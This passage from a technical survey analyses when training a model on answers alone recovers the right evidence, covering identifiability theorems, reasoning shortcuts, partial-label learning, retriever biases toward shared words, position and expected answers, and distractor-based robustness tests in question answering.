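$$\sigma(y, \ldots, y) \neq \sigma(y', \ldots, y') \quad \text{whenever } y \neq y'$$

Suppose the training data consist of one image repeated, and the model always misreads *y* as *y′*. It then outputs σ(*y′*, …, *y′*). If this equals the correct output, σ(*y*, …, *y*), no training example can expose the mistake. Sums do expose it, since misreading two 3s as two 4s changes the answer from 6 to 8.

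Exclusive-or (XOR) fails it. XOR takes two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. A model that swaps 0 and 1 throughout does this:

| True bits | Correct output | Bits the model reads | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Every output is right even though every hidden label is wrong. More data can't help, because the table already covers all the cases. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces such failures to symmetries, which are changes to the hidden labels that leave every output unchanged.

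If σ does satisfy the condition, Wang and colleagues prove that the hidden error must vanish along with the visible error. Let $R_{hid}$ be the probability of misclassifying an item, $R_{out}$ the probability of a wrong output, and *c* the number of possible labels. Then

$$R_{hid} \leq \left(c^{\,2M-2}\, R_{out}\right)^{1/M}$$

To prove the theorem, let $E_{ij}$ be the probability that an item has label *i* and the model reads it as *j*, so that $R_{hid}$ is the sum of all the $E_{ij}$ with *i* ≠ *j*. The theorem assumes that the *M* items are independent draws, so the chance of making the same mistake on all of them is $E_{ij}^M$. *M*-unambiguity implies that the output is wrong whenever this happens, so $R_{out}$ is at least the sum of the $E_{ij}^M$ with *i* ≠ *j*. A standard inequality between sums and sums of powers then gives the result.

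The guarantee is weak in practice. With two digits, the bound allows a model that gets only one sum in 10,000 wrong to misread 10% of digits. The number of training examples the theorem requires grows roughly as $c^{2M-2}/\epsilon^M$, where ε is the acceptable hidden error. For ε = 0.1, this factor is 10,000 with two digits and 10 billion with four.

A stricter condition gives a better bound. If changing the label in some position always changes the output, the hidden error shrinks in proportion to the output error. Sums satisfy this condition, but products don't, because zero times anything is zero.

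The condition is necessary only for a guarantee that must hold for every possible data distribution and without outside information. For example, knowing that only 10% of the bits in the XOR task are 1s would be enough to reject the swapped model, which would label 90% of them as 1s.

### Counting the wrong solutions

Related work on neuro-symbolic systems counts how many wrong solutions fit the labels. In these systems, a neural network predicts concepts from an input, and fixed logical rules compute the label from those concepts. A reasoning shortcut is a way of predicting concepts that fits the training labels as well as possible but gets the concepts wrong.

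Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, derive an exact count for the case where the training data cover every combination of concepts. Let $S_y$ be the set of combinations that produce label *y*. A network with no restrictions can read each member of $S_y$ as any member of the same set, so the number of deterministic solutions with perfect labels is

$$\prod_y |S_y|^{|S_y|}$$

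The number of solutions that fit the labels equals one only if every label has a single explanation. For the XOR of three bits, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1s, four combinations give 0 and four give 1. There are therefore 4⁴ × 4⁴, or 65,536, solutions, and all but one are shortcuts.

Three-bit XOR nevertheless satisfies *M*-unambiguity, since 0, 0, 0 gives 0 and 1, 1, 1 gives 1. The two results are consistent because they allow different models. Wang and colleagues' theorem applies to a single classifier that reads each bit separately. Such a classifier must either keep the bit, swap it, always read 0 or always read 1, and only keeping it gets every output right. Sharing one rule across all three positions therefore reduces the number of solutions from 65,536 to one.

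Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, saw the same effect in trained models. They trained three kinds of neuro-symbolic system on all eight combinations of three bits, and kept 30 runs of each that fitted the labels almost perfectly. All of those runs had learned shortcuts, but none did when the researchers forced the network to read each concept separately.

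Suppose question *i* has $k_i$ passages from which the reader would give the accepted answer. If a retriever could choose a passage for each question independently, there would be $k_1 \times k_2 \times \cdots$ combinations that produce every accepted answer. Ten questions with two such passages each have 1,024 combinations. If only one passage in each pair supports the answer, only one combination uses evidence for every question. A real retriever applies the same weights to every question, which rules out most of the wrong combinations, but it can still learn any wrong rule that produces the accepted answers across the whole training set.

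Labels that fit more than one solution make a shortcut possible, but they aren't enough to predict that a model will learn one. Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, trained models on arithmetic with handwritten digits and found 94 cases in which a model gave the right result from wrong digits. All 94 occurred in products equal to zero, where Wang and colleagues' stricter condition fails. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 took the role of zero, all such errors moved from zero to 7. The theory also flagged twelve other target values as ambiguous for these models, but none of them produced an error.

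### How well passages fit these models

Partial-label learning comes closer to string matching. In this setting, each training example comes with a set of candidate labels that includes the true one, much as a question comes with a set of passages that contain the answer string. The difficulty of such a problem depends on its ambiguity degree, which *On the Power of Deep but Naive Partial Label Learning* (2020) gives as

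$$\gamma = \sup_{x,\,y,\,\bar{y} \neq y} \Pr\left[\,\bar{y} \in S \mid x, y\,\right]$$

Here *x* is the input, *y* its true label, $\bar{y}$ a wrong label and *S* the candidate set. The supremum picks out the worst case, so γ is the highest probability with which any one wrong label accompanies the true one. Liu and Dietterich proved that if γ is below 1, a model that fits the candidate sets will learn the true labels, given enough data. The reason is that a wrong choice goes unnoticed with probability at most γ, so

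$$R_{hid} \leq \frac{R_{out}}{1-\gamma}$$

where $R_{out}$ is now the probability of choosing a label outside the candidate set. If γ is 0.9 and the model falls outside the set 1% of the time, its true error is at most 10%. If γ is 1, some wrong label is always among the candidates and the bound disappears. Wang and colleagues show that *M*-unambiguity extends this condition to several items at once.

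The theorem applies to retrieval only by analogy. In a fixed corpus, the food-tax passage contains "seven" every time the Alabama question comes up, so γ is 1 when that question is considered alone. The condition is useful only if the competing labels are kinds of passage, such as "supports the answer" and "shares the most words with the question". It then depends on whether the wrong kind of passage always contains the answer.

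Multiple-instance learning is another closely related problem, in which a label applies to a whole bag of items and the bag is positive if at least one item is. A retrieved set of passages is such a bag if we ask whether any of them supports the answer. *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class* (2011) gives a simple example where bag labels can't identify the positive items. If every bag holds one positive and one negative item, all the bags are positive, so the labels can't distinguish the two kinds. A training set in which every question retrieves both a supporting passage and a food-tax passage would have this problem.

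Results are more favorable when the items in a bag are drawn independently. *Learning Neural Networks with Two Nonlinear Layers in Polynomial Time* (2017) describes a result by Blum and Kalai, who reduced that case to ordinary learning with noise in one direction. Peng and Zhang (2019), in *Address Instance-level Label Prediction in Multiple Instance Learning*, prove that under the same assumption one can estimate the error on individual items without item labels. Retrieved passages, however, are far from independent because they are all retrieved for the same question.

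The main theorem assumes that σ is known, but in a retrieval system σ is the reader, which changes during training. Wang and colleagues also prove a version in which the learner knows only a class of candidate functions. It requires that, for any true label and any wrong one, every function in the class give a wrong output for at least one mixture of the two. A reader that answers "seven" from memory, whatever passage it receives, gives no wrong output for any mixture, so the condition fails if the class of possible readers includes one like it.

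These theorems also describe what happens as visible errors approach zero. But EMDR² still answered almost half of the questions in the Natural Questions test set incorrectly, and at that error rate the bounds rule out almost nothing.

For search agents, the hidden choices include every query. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) notes that a learner that sees only final outcomes can judge a step only by whether the step changes how often the outcome is good.

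*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that total rewards can replace step-by-step rewards with an increase in the data needed that is at most polynomial in the number of steps. However, the theorem is about learning to earn a high reward, which an agent can also do by guessing answers well, so it doesn't show that answer labels identify the right evidence.

### When each question has only one document

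Even a system that always has the right document can fit the answer labels without using it, as Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*.

Their proposition supposes that each training question $q_i$ appears with exactly one document $D_i$, and that a rule *f*, which reads both, answers correctly. Then there is a rule *g* that reads only the question and makes the same predictions on all the training data. The proof consists of writing *g* down:

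$$p_g(a \mid q_i) = p_f(a \mid q_i, D_i)$$

Each $q_i$ has only one document, so this defines a single value of *g* for each training question. On other questions, *g* can do anything. *f* and *g* give every training answer the same probability, so they have the same loss. But replacing $D_i$ with a different document can change only *f*'s answer. The same construction works word by word, so training a model to imitate written reasoning doesn't distinguish *f* from *g* either.

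The proposition shows only that *g* exists, and *g* could be a lookup table of training questions that would be useless on new ones. A language model that already stores many facts is a more serious case, because it can answer even new questions without the document. A test set with one document per question can't reveal this, for the same reason that the training set can't.

Xu and colleagues also give a small model of how memory and evidence combine. Suppose the log-odds of "seven" over "six" are *u* + *v*, where *u* comes from the question alone and *v* from a document that supports "seven". If an editor changes the document to support "six", the log-odds become *u* − *v*. Two models with different values show the problem:

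| Model | *u* (memory) | *v* (document) | Probability of "seven", original document | Probability of "seven", edited document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly reads | 1 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| Mostly remembers | 3 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

On the original document the loss depends only on the sum, which is 4 for both models, so training can't tell them apart.

Training on both documents breaks the tie. A rule that reads only the question has to give "seven" the same probability *p* in both cases, which leaves at most 1 − *p* for "six". Its average loss is then at least

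$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log p + \log(1-p)\right] \geq \log 2 \approx 0.69$$

with equality at *p* = ½. If it always outputs a single answer, it can be right for at most one of the two documents. With *K* documents that support *K* different answers, the minimum loss rises to log *K* and the maximum accuracy falls to 1/*K*. A rule that reads the document can bring its loss as close to zero as one likes. In the table, the average loss over the pair is 0.07 for the model that mostly reads and 1.07 for the one that mostly remembers.

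Pairs of this kind exclude rules that ignore the document, but not every rule that misuses it. For example, if the number of districts is the only number in the text, a model that copies any number it sees will get both versions right. Xu and colleagues also built a training method on such pairs and tested how often models keep the old answer, which is evidence about how much they rely on memory.

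### A worked example with shared words

A wrong rule can also use the documents and select a passage containing the answer most of the time. For example, a training set might have 1,000 questions, each with several candidate passages. The evidence rule picks the passage that states the fact in question. The overlap rule picks the passage that shares the most words with the question. In this example, the evidence rule's passage always contains the answer, and the overlap rule's passage contains it for 900 questions.

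Only the other 100 questions support the evidence rule over the overlap rule. That is enough if they stay in the data, since a random sample of 50 questions would include at least one of them more than 99% of the time. The ambiguity degree γ is 0.9, and a model that fits every label cannot follow the overlap rule.

Now suppose the builder tries to remove questions that the corpus can't answer. The builder runs each question through BM25, which also scores passages by shared words, and drops the question if the top passage lacks the answer. If BM25 always picks the same passage as the overlap rule, this filter removes exactly the 100 questions that distinguish the two rules.

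| Training set | Questions | Overlap rule finds the answer | Evidence rule finds the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,000 | 90% | 100% |
| Filter removes half of the 100 | 950 | 94.7% | 100% |
| Filter removes all 100 | 900 | 100% | 100% |

In the last row γ is 1, and nothing in the labels favors evidence. Collecting more questions through the same filter wouldn't help.

Errors in the labels can give the wrong rule the lowest loss, which is worse than a tie. Suppose there is no filter, but for 120 questions the supporting passage has "7" where the accepted answer is "seven". String matching then counts the evidence rule as correct on 880 questions and the overlap rule as correct on 900.

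In an experiment that resembles the filtered case, Marconato, Vergari and their colleagues trained models to add pairs of digits but used only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. A model can therefore swap even and odd digits and still get every sum right. One of their systems scored 99.3 out of 100 on the sums and 0.2 on the digits, even though it read each digit separately. A little outside information can fix this. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) reports a method that used one labeled image of each digit on a similar task and identified 96% of digits correctly, compared with 27% for a related method without labeled images.

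Before training BAR-RAG's selector, Sun and colleagues filter questions by whether the reader's success varies, much as R3 does. This is less risky than filtering by shared words, which can drop questions for which the choice of passages matters most, because the selector could learn little about that choice from the questions Sun and colleagues drop.

### Conditions in practice

Four conditions make it more likely that training on answers will lead to the right evidence. They rest on different kinds of support.

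1. The evidence is reachable, meaning that the corpus contains it and the retriever sometimes returns it. If the retriever never does, any correct answer must come from somewhere else, which is a matter of logic. The practical harm is an inference from experiments, such as the one in which a search agent improved after Zhao, Ding and colleagues dropped the training questions whose gold evidence was missing.

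2. Spurious passages vary, so that no single wrong rule keeps finding the answer. There is a theorem for partial-label learning, where γ must be below 1. Its extension to passages is an analogy, supported by experiments such as DistDR's, in which training on answers found most of the gold evidence in HotpotQA.

3. The answer isn't predictable without the evidence. Two theorems apply here. With one document per question, a rule that ignores the document can fit the labels perfectly, and with paired documents that support different answers, it can't. How often trained models actually rely on such a rule is a question for experiments.

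4. The starting retriever is good enough. This is purely an inference from experiments, and no theorem here gives a threshold. EMDR² did well from a moderately good start, while ORQA did very badly from poor ones. Wang and colleagues' digit experiments show the effect where the labels do contain enough information. They trained a classifier on weighted sums of three digits with unknown weights, using only the most probable explanation of each sum, much as hard EM does. From a random start it reached 21% accuracy on the digits. After a first round of training on just 16 labeled digits, the same method reached 97% with the same 4,000 sums.

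## How do models come to follow shared words or an expected answer instead of evidence?

Real models learn something close to the previous section's hypothetical overlap rule, which picks the passage that shares the most words with the question. The rule is easy to learn because it usually works. A passage about Alabama's districts will nearly always contain the words "Alabama" and "districts". But shared words don't show that a passage states the relation the question asks about, which here is the number of districts in a state. The food-tax sentence, for example, mentions Alabama but not its districts.

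Searching by shared words can also miss good evidence. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*. The passage that answers it describes an actor who played "the villain Sauron", so a search for the words "bad guy" would probably miss it.

A model that already predicts a certain answer can take another shortcut by looking for passages that mention it. Training on answers alone might encourage both shortcuts, but models trained with evidence labels use them too.

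### Distractor sentences for readers

The best-known early demonstration is Jia and Liang's *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017). They took SQuAD questions, each with its paragraph of gold evidence, and added one sentence to the end of the paragraph. The sentence resembled the question but didn't answer it.

1. Change the question so that it asks about something else. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about an NBC division and foreign distribution.
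2. Choose a fake answer of the same type as the real one, such as "Central Park".
3. Turn the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have crowd workers correct the grammar, and have others discard any sentence that contradicts the right answer.

For each question, Jia and Liang tried up to five such sentences and kept the one that lowered the model's score the most. Average F1 across 16 published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4. Among the four models they studied closely, 96.6% of the new errors were answers copied from the added sentence. People were much less affected, with F1 falling from 92.6 to 89.2 when the added sentence was picked at random.

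Some of the details suggest that shared words are the cause. One model kept its correct answer more often when the question and the original paragraph shared a phrase. A four-word match occurred in 41.5% of the cases it got right and 21.0% of those it got wrong. It also did better on short questions, where changing one word removes much of the overlap between the question and the distractor. But overlap doesn't explain everything. Ten-word strings of gibberish chosen to mislead the four models cut their average F1 to 6.7 when the strings could include words from the question. Strings limited to common English words still cut it to 46.1.

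Training on distractors helped one model mainly against distractors like those it had already seen. Its F1 on the altered paragraphs rose from 34.8 to 70.4. But when Jia and Liang put the distractor at the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored only 39.2, compared with 34.3 without the extra training. It had apparently learned another shortcut, which was to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) later shuffled the sentences so that models could no longer identify the distractor by its position.

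Later models resist distractors better, but distractors still lower their scores. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024), GPT-4's F1 fell from 87.1 to 79.9 with two plausible fake paragraphs, and from 91.1 to 77.0 with four. That test used 250 questions and a model that is now old, but *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that newer reasoning models also fail when their input contains distractors.

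In a retrieval system, the distractors come from the search engine. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, gave language models one irrelevant passage at a time, told them to decline if it didn't contain the answer, and measured the probability that they would answer anyway. The models were more likely to answer when the retriever had ranked the irrelevant passage higher. Adding a reranker, a second model that reorders the results, made the top few irrelevant passages even more distracting. Fine-tuning on the most distracting passages improved answer accuracy by up to 7.5%. Amiraz and colleagues excluded any passage that contained the right answer, so their measure doesn't cover cases like the food-tax sentence, where the distraction leads to a correct answer.

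### Which surface features raise a retriever's score

In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested retrievers that compare vectors. They started from facts that link two entities, such as the game *Assassin's Creed Unity* and its publisher, Ubisoft. Each query names the first entity and asks for the second, and a single sentence in the source article contains both. They built pairs of documents around this evidence sentence, varying one feature within each pair.

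| Feature | First document | Second document |
|---|---|---|
| Literal matching | Uses the query's form of the name ("US") | Uses another form ("United States") |
| Brevity | Evidence sentence alone | Evidence sentence plus other text from the article |
| Early position | Evidence sentence first | Evidence sentence last |
| Repetition | Evidence plus two sentences that repeat the name | Evidence plus two sentences without the name |

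The retrievers tended to give the first document a higher score in all four tests, and repetition had the weakest effect. The features therefore affect the score, but a user would get the answer from either document in a pair because both contain the evidence.

A fifth test paired a document that had these features with one that had the evidence. The first document, the "foil", gives the name of the game twice, followed by a sentence that mentions the game but not its publisher. The other has the evidence sentence in the middle of eight sentences about an unrelated subject, such as a town in Nigeria. Across 250 pairs, the eight retrievers scored the document with the evidence higher than the foil 0.4% to 8.0% of the time. One of them, Dragon RoBERTa, did so for 0.8% of the pairs, although it had a recall of 75% in the top ten results on Natural Questions.

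The foil test is extreme. Few documents about a Nigerian town would have a sentence about a video game in the middle, and most of these retrievers must represent the whole document with one vector. The test also changes several features at once, so it doesn't show how much shared words contribute. Fayyaz and colleagues also checked 60 ordinary retrieval errors by hand, which gives a better idea of what happens in practice. They attributed 33 at least partly to long documents, 11 to literal matching, 6 to repetition and 2 to position.

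The effect on answers depends on what the favored document contains. Given the evidence document, GPT-4o answered 93.6% of the questions correctly and the smaller GPT-4o-mini answered 88.0%. Given the foil, the models were slightly less accurate than with no document. Fayyaz and colleagues then added a false statement to the foil, for example that Electronic Arts published the game. The retrievers ranked this version above the evidence in at least 98.8% of pairs, and it led to a 34% drop in performance compared with no document.

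Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Masking or Mitigating?*, tried to reduce these biases by having a language model rewrite the query. Their results show why the usual measure needs care. Both studies report a *t*-statistic, which for *n* pairs is

$$t = \frac{\text{mean score difference}}{\text{standard deviation}/\sqrt{n}}$$

With 200 pairs, a mean difference of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 give a *t* of about 14. Doubling the standard deviation halves *t* to about 7, even though the biased document's average advantage is the same. Simple rewriting cut the average *t* from 8.72 to 4.02, but it did little on the foil test. Two of the three retrievers stayed at 0.0% and 0.8%, and the third rose only from 2.0% to 3.6%. Goyal and colleagues concluded that the rewriting had mostly made the scores noisier.

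A method called HyDE worked better on the foils. A language model writes a passage that might answer the question, and the retriever searches with that passage instead of the question. HyDE raised accuracy to 20.0% for the best of the three retrievers, but only to 2.8% and 4.0% for the others.

### How training data create a position bias

The preference for early evidence has the clearest explanation, because *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?* (Yu, Han and Park, 2026) varied the training data directly. A language model wrote questions that could be answered only from the beginning, middle or end of a Wikipedia article, and three other models checked them. Yu and colleagues then trained eight language models as retrievers, each on four versions of the data with about 41,000 examples. In three versions, the evidence was always in the same third of the article,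 and in the fourth it was in each third equally often.

All eight models learned to favor evidence in the position where it had appeared during training. One benchmark scored models from 0 to 1, with higher scores when the right document was nearer the top. On early evidence, Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.672 after training on beginnings and 0.415 after training on ends. On the latest evidence, it scored 0.407 and 0.702, respectively. Sensitivity to position was defined as one minus the ratio of the worst score to the best. Balanced training reduced it by 56% to 87% compared with the worst of the three skewed versions.

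Standard benchmarks can hide the problem or even favor models that have it. In HotpotQA and the fact-checking dataset FEVER, most of the evidence comes early. The models trained on beginnings averaged 0.338 on HotpotQA and 0.491 on FEVER, compared with 0.284 and 0.357 for the balanced models. The balanced models did better on SciFact, where evidence is more spread out.

Every training question in the experiment was labeled with a document that contained the evidence. The retrievers still learned a shortcut because position predicted relevance as well as meaning did.

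### Searching for the expected answer

A retriever may in effect guess the answer to a question even if, unlike HyDE, it isn't designed to. Most retrievers are built from language models, which may already associate one answer more strongly with the question than others. The question's vector may then be close to passages that mention that answer. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) tested this on eight retrievers, with 1,000 examples for each.

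One question asks for the country of citizenship of Mukul Roy. The expected answer is India, and the alternative, drawn from the answers to similar questions, is Bulgaria. Avigad and colleagues first measured how strongly the retriever's underlying model favors India, without showing it any passage:

$$x = \log p(\text{India}) - \log p(\text{Bulgaria})$$

They then compared the scores of two passages in each of two settings.

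- In the object contrast, both passages state the relation in the question. One gives Roy citizenship in India and the other in Bulgaria. A retriever that ignored the identity of the country would favor each about half the time.
- In the relation–object conflict, one passage gives Roy citizenship in Bulgaria and the other states that Roy died in India. A retriever that followed the relation would always favor the first.

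In the table, the correlations are between *x* and the difference in the two passages' scores. The percentages show how often the passage with the expected answer scored higher.

| Retriever | Object contrast, correlation | Object contrast, expected answer higher | Conflict, correlation | Conflict, expected answer higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 0.21 | 62.5% | 0.19 | 36.6% |
| Spider | 0.29 | 66.9% | 0.22 | 40.6% |
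| Spider-NQ | 0.41 | 75.0% | 0.30 | 42.5% |
| Spider-Trivia | 0.48 | 75.5% | 0.26 | 39.8% |
| Contriever | 0.29 | 72.3% | 0.13 | 38.2% |
| E5-large | 0.45 | 91.5% | 0.30 | 56.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.52 | 90.9% | 0.28 | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 | 94.6% | 0.29 | 65.0% |

All the correlations are positive, so the retrievers tended to favor the expected answer more when the underlying model was more confident of it. The link is moderate at most. A correlation of 0.52 accounts for about 27% of the variation in score differences, and a correlation of 0.13 accounts for less than 2%.

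The percentages are harder to interpret. Avigad and colleagues kept only examples where the model already favored the expected answer and both answers were a single token (a word or piece of a word), so the rates don't apply to questions in general. The passages are also one-sentence templates, and the sentence about Bulgaria is false, so ranking a true statement above it isn't obviously a mistake. In the conflict setting, the results vary greatly with the relation. For Qwen3-8B, the passage with the wrong relation scored higher on 99.2% of questions about manufacturers but on none about diplomatic relations. The replacement for "manufactured by" could be "owned by", and a company that owns a product often makes it, so some of these passages provide weak evidence.

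To test natural text without the templates or false statements, Avigad and colleagues used QAMPARI, a dataset of questions with several correct answers. All the retrievers tended to rank passages for an answer the model already favored above those for other correct answers. However, better-known answers may also have more or clearer passages written about them, which could explain part of the difference.

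The bias does little harm when the expected answer is the only right one. But in the earlier example where Alabama loses a seat, a retriever still biased toward "seven" might rank an outdated page above the corrected one, so the reader would never receive the evidence for "six".

### How much is answer-only training to blame?

In principle, string-match labels reward a retriever for searching for the answer it expects. If it can guess "seven" from the question, it can match the labels by fetching passages that contain "seven". Gold labels mostly reward this too, because gold passages usually contain the answer.

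DPR's training recipe shows how similar the two kinds of supervision can be. For Natural Questions, it used gold passages as positives. For TriviaQA, it used passages that BM25 ranked highly and that contained the answer. Karpukhin and colleagues dropped a TriviaQA question if none of the top 100 passages contained the answer, which removed 23% of the training questions. This was a milder version of the harmful filter in the previous section's example. The BM25 positives also shared many words with the question. But in both datasets, each question was also paired with a negative passage that BM25 ranked highly but that didn't contain the answer, so the retriever couldn't succeed by word overlap alone. It could do better by favoring passages that contained the answer, and the food-tax sentence would never be one of these negatives because it contains the answer.

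The results for Spider offer the closest comparison of training methods. In *Learning to Retrieve Passages without Supervision*, Ram, Shachaf and colleagues (2021) first trained Spider without questions. They took two passages from the same article that shared a phrase, cut a short piece containing the phrase from one passage as the query, and trained the model to find the other passage. They then fine-tuned copies of Spider on DPR's training data, using gold passages for Spider-NQ and string matches for Spider-Trivia.

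Fine-tuning seems to have strengthened the preference for expected answers, from 66.9% in the object contrast to 75.0% with gold passages and 75.5% with string matches. In the conflict setting, Spider-Trivia chose the wrong relation slightly less often than Spider-NQ, but the difference is small enough to be chance. These results give no sign that string matching makes the bias worse. However, the two copies also learned from different questions, and Avigad and colleagues tested each on its own set of examples. The original Spider's training also put some pressure on it to search for an answer. Ram and colleagues sometimes deleted the shared phrase from the query, so the model had to find a passage containing a phrase it couldn't see, which is much like guessing an answer and searching for it.

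Contriever did similarly on the foil test, preferring the evidence in 0.4% of pairs after training without labels and 0.8% after further training on MS MARCO's human labels. Labels did help with a simpler task, in which Fayyaz and colleagues compared documents that opened with either the evidence sentence or another sentence about the same entity. The version of Contriever trained without labels tended to score the document without the answer higher. The models that Jia and Liang fooled had also trained on gold paragraphs, with the answer's exact location marked.

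Models can therefore learn these shortcuts without answer-only training. Whether answer-only training strengthens the shortcuts is unknown, because none of these studies trained the same model on the same questions twice, once with gold passages and once with passages chosen because they contain the answer string, and compared the biases. Karpukhin and colleagues compared both kinds of training passage and found only a small gain from gold passages, but they measured retrieval accuracy, where any passage containing the answer counts as a success.

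The pre-trained model probably contributes as well. Avigad and colleagues calculated *x* from each language model as it was before retrieval training, and *x* still predicted the finished retriever's preferences, with correlations of 0.13 to 0.60 in the object contrast. This suggests the expectations come largely from pre-training, though it doesn't show whether retrieval training was needed to turn them into a ranking bias.

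### When is overlap a fair clue?

Lee and colleagues found with ORQA that a good retriever shouldn't ignore shared words. If the question names a particular book or person, a passage with that exact name is more likely to be relevant. Adding BM25's score to a learned retriever's can also help. On TriviaQA, this raised the share of questions with the answer in Spider's top 20 passages from 75.8% to 80.0%. A similar combination raised DPR's share from 63.2% to 71.5% on SQuAD, but lowered it from 78.4% to 76.6% on Natural Questions.

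A retriever relies too much on shared words when they outweigh the evidence. To see how to test for this, suppose a retriever scores each passage as *o* + *we*, where *o* is the number of important words the passage shares with the question, *e* is 1 if the passage supports the answer and 0 if it doesn't, and *w* is the weight given to that support. Suppose also that the question is how many districts there are in the state of Alabama, and the important words are "districts", "state" and "Alabama".

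| Passage | *o* | *e* | Score if *w* = 5 | Score if *w* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state of Alabama has seven districts. | 3 | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Alabamians elect seven US representatives, one per constituency. | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Farming is common in several districts of the state of Alabama. | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Both retrievers score the first passage above the second, which shows only that they use word overlap. Fayyaz and colleagues' literal-matching test makes this kind of comparison, so it also shows only that retrievers use overlap, as does the correlation of 0.43 that Goyal and colleagues found between retrieval scores and word overlap. Detecting over-reliance requires comparing the second passage with the third. The retriever with *w* = 5 ranks the evidence higher, while the one with *w* = 2 ranks the sentence about farming higher.

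The NoLiMa benchmark tests whether readers rely on words shared between the question and the evidence by removing most of them from the evidence. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), a long text mentions that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. Answering requires the fact that the opera house is in Dresden, so a reader could fail either because it relies on shared words or because it lacks that fact. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) also requires the reader to cite the supporting sentence, which helps distinguish readers that found the sentence from those that guessed the name.

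The foil test and the relation–object conflict test both set evidence against a misleading cue, but neither isolates the effect of shared words. The foil also differs from the evidence document in length, repetition and the position of the key sentence. In the conflict test, the answer varies but both passages name the same person. A cleaner test would use true passages of equal length, with the key sentence in the same place, and vary only the shared words and whether the passage answers the question.

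## How can a model answer a multi-hop question without joining the facts?

A model can also avoid the evidence in a multi-hop question by skipping the link between the facts. The intended way to answer the Billy Giles question is to find out that Giles died in Belfast, then look up the currency used there. But a model can often get the answer from the supplied passages without the intermediate step. Evidence labels don't remove this problem, because it comes partly from the questions and passages themselves.

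### One question, three shortcuts

*Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) discusses a HotpotQA question that asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat is protected by the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala, a Congolese nature reserve. One gold paragraph says that the reserve protects the habitat of the bonobo. The other says that the bonobo was formerly called the pygmy chimpanzee. The model receives both, along with eight distractor paragraphs. It is supposed to identify the animal as the bonobo from the first gold paragraph, then find the bonobo's former name in the second.

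The easiest shortcut is to look for the expected type of answer. Only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a model that looks for an animal will find "pygmy chimpanzee" without reading about the reserve.

Now suppose that one of the distractors described lions. The model could no longer find the answer by type alone, but the bonobo paragraph might still be the only one that gives an animal's former name. The model could then answer using only the last hop of the question, without working out which animal the reserve protects.

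A model can also find both facts without connecting them. Suppose it has to name its evidence as well as answer the question. It can find the reserve paragraph by matching the word "Lomako" and separately find the bonobo paragraph by looking for a former name. HotpotQA's joint score would give it full marks for the answer and the evidence. But if someone edited the reserve paragraph to say that the reserve protects okapis, the model would still answer "pygmy chimpanzee".

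### How common were these shortcuts in HotpotQA?

About 80% of HotpotQA's questions are bridge questions like this one, in which an entity such as the bonobo links the two paragraphs, according to *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA* (2023). The other 20% compare two things. Three studies in 2019 found that many of the bridge questions could be answered without linking the paragraphs.

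Min and colleagues built a model that couldn't join facts from different paragraphs because it processed the question with one paragraph at a time, using BERT, a language model from 2018. For each paragraph, it produced an answer and a score for how likely the paragraph was to contain no answer, then kept the answer with the lowest score. Its F1 was 67.1 on the validation set, while the leading model at the time scored 69.8 on the test set. When the researchers cut each question to five words, starting from the question word, the model still scored 52.1.

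Graduate students could do this too, scoring 82.1 F1 on 200 bridge questions without the paragraph that identified the bridge. Another group, which saw all ten paragraphs, scored 87.4. To find out why, Min and colleagues sorted 100 bridge questions by hand.

| What the question needed | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both paragraphs | 27% | In which city is the university where Ralph Hefferline taught psychology? (The distractors mention other universities.) |
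| One paragraph, because the distractors were weak | 35% | What government position did the actress who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell* hold? (Only one actress in the ten paragraphs held one.) |
| One paragraph, because part of the question was redundant | 26% | Which industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures? (It had only one founder.) |
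| One paragraph, because the question had only one hop | 8% | When did Poison release the album *Shut Up, Make Love*? |

The remaining 4% were excluded because the annotated answers were wrong or ambiguous. Comparison questions were harder to answer from a single paragraph. The single-paragraph model did little better than chance on those that required facts about both things, such as which of two writers was born first.

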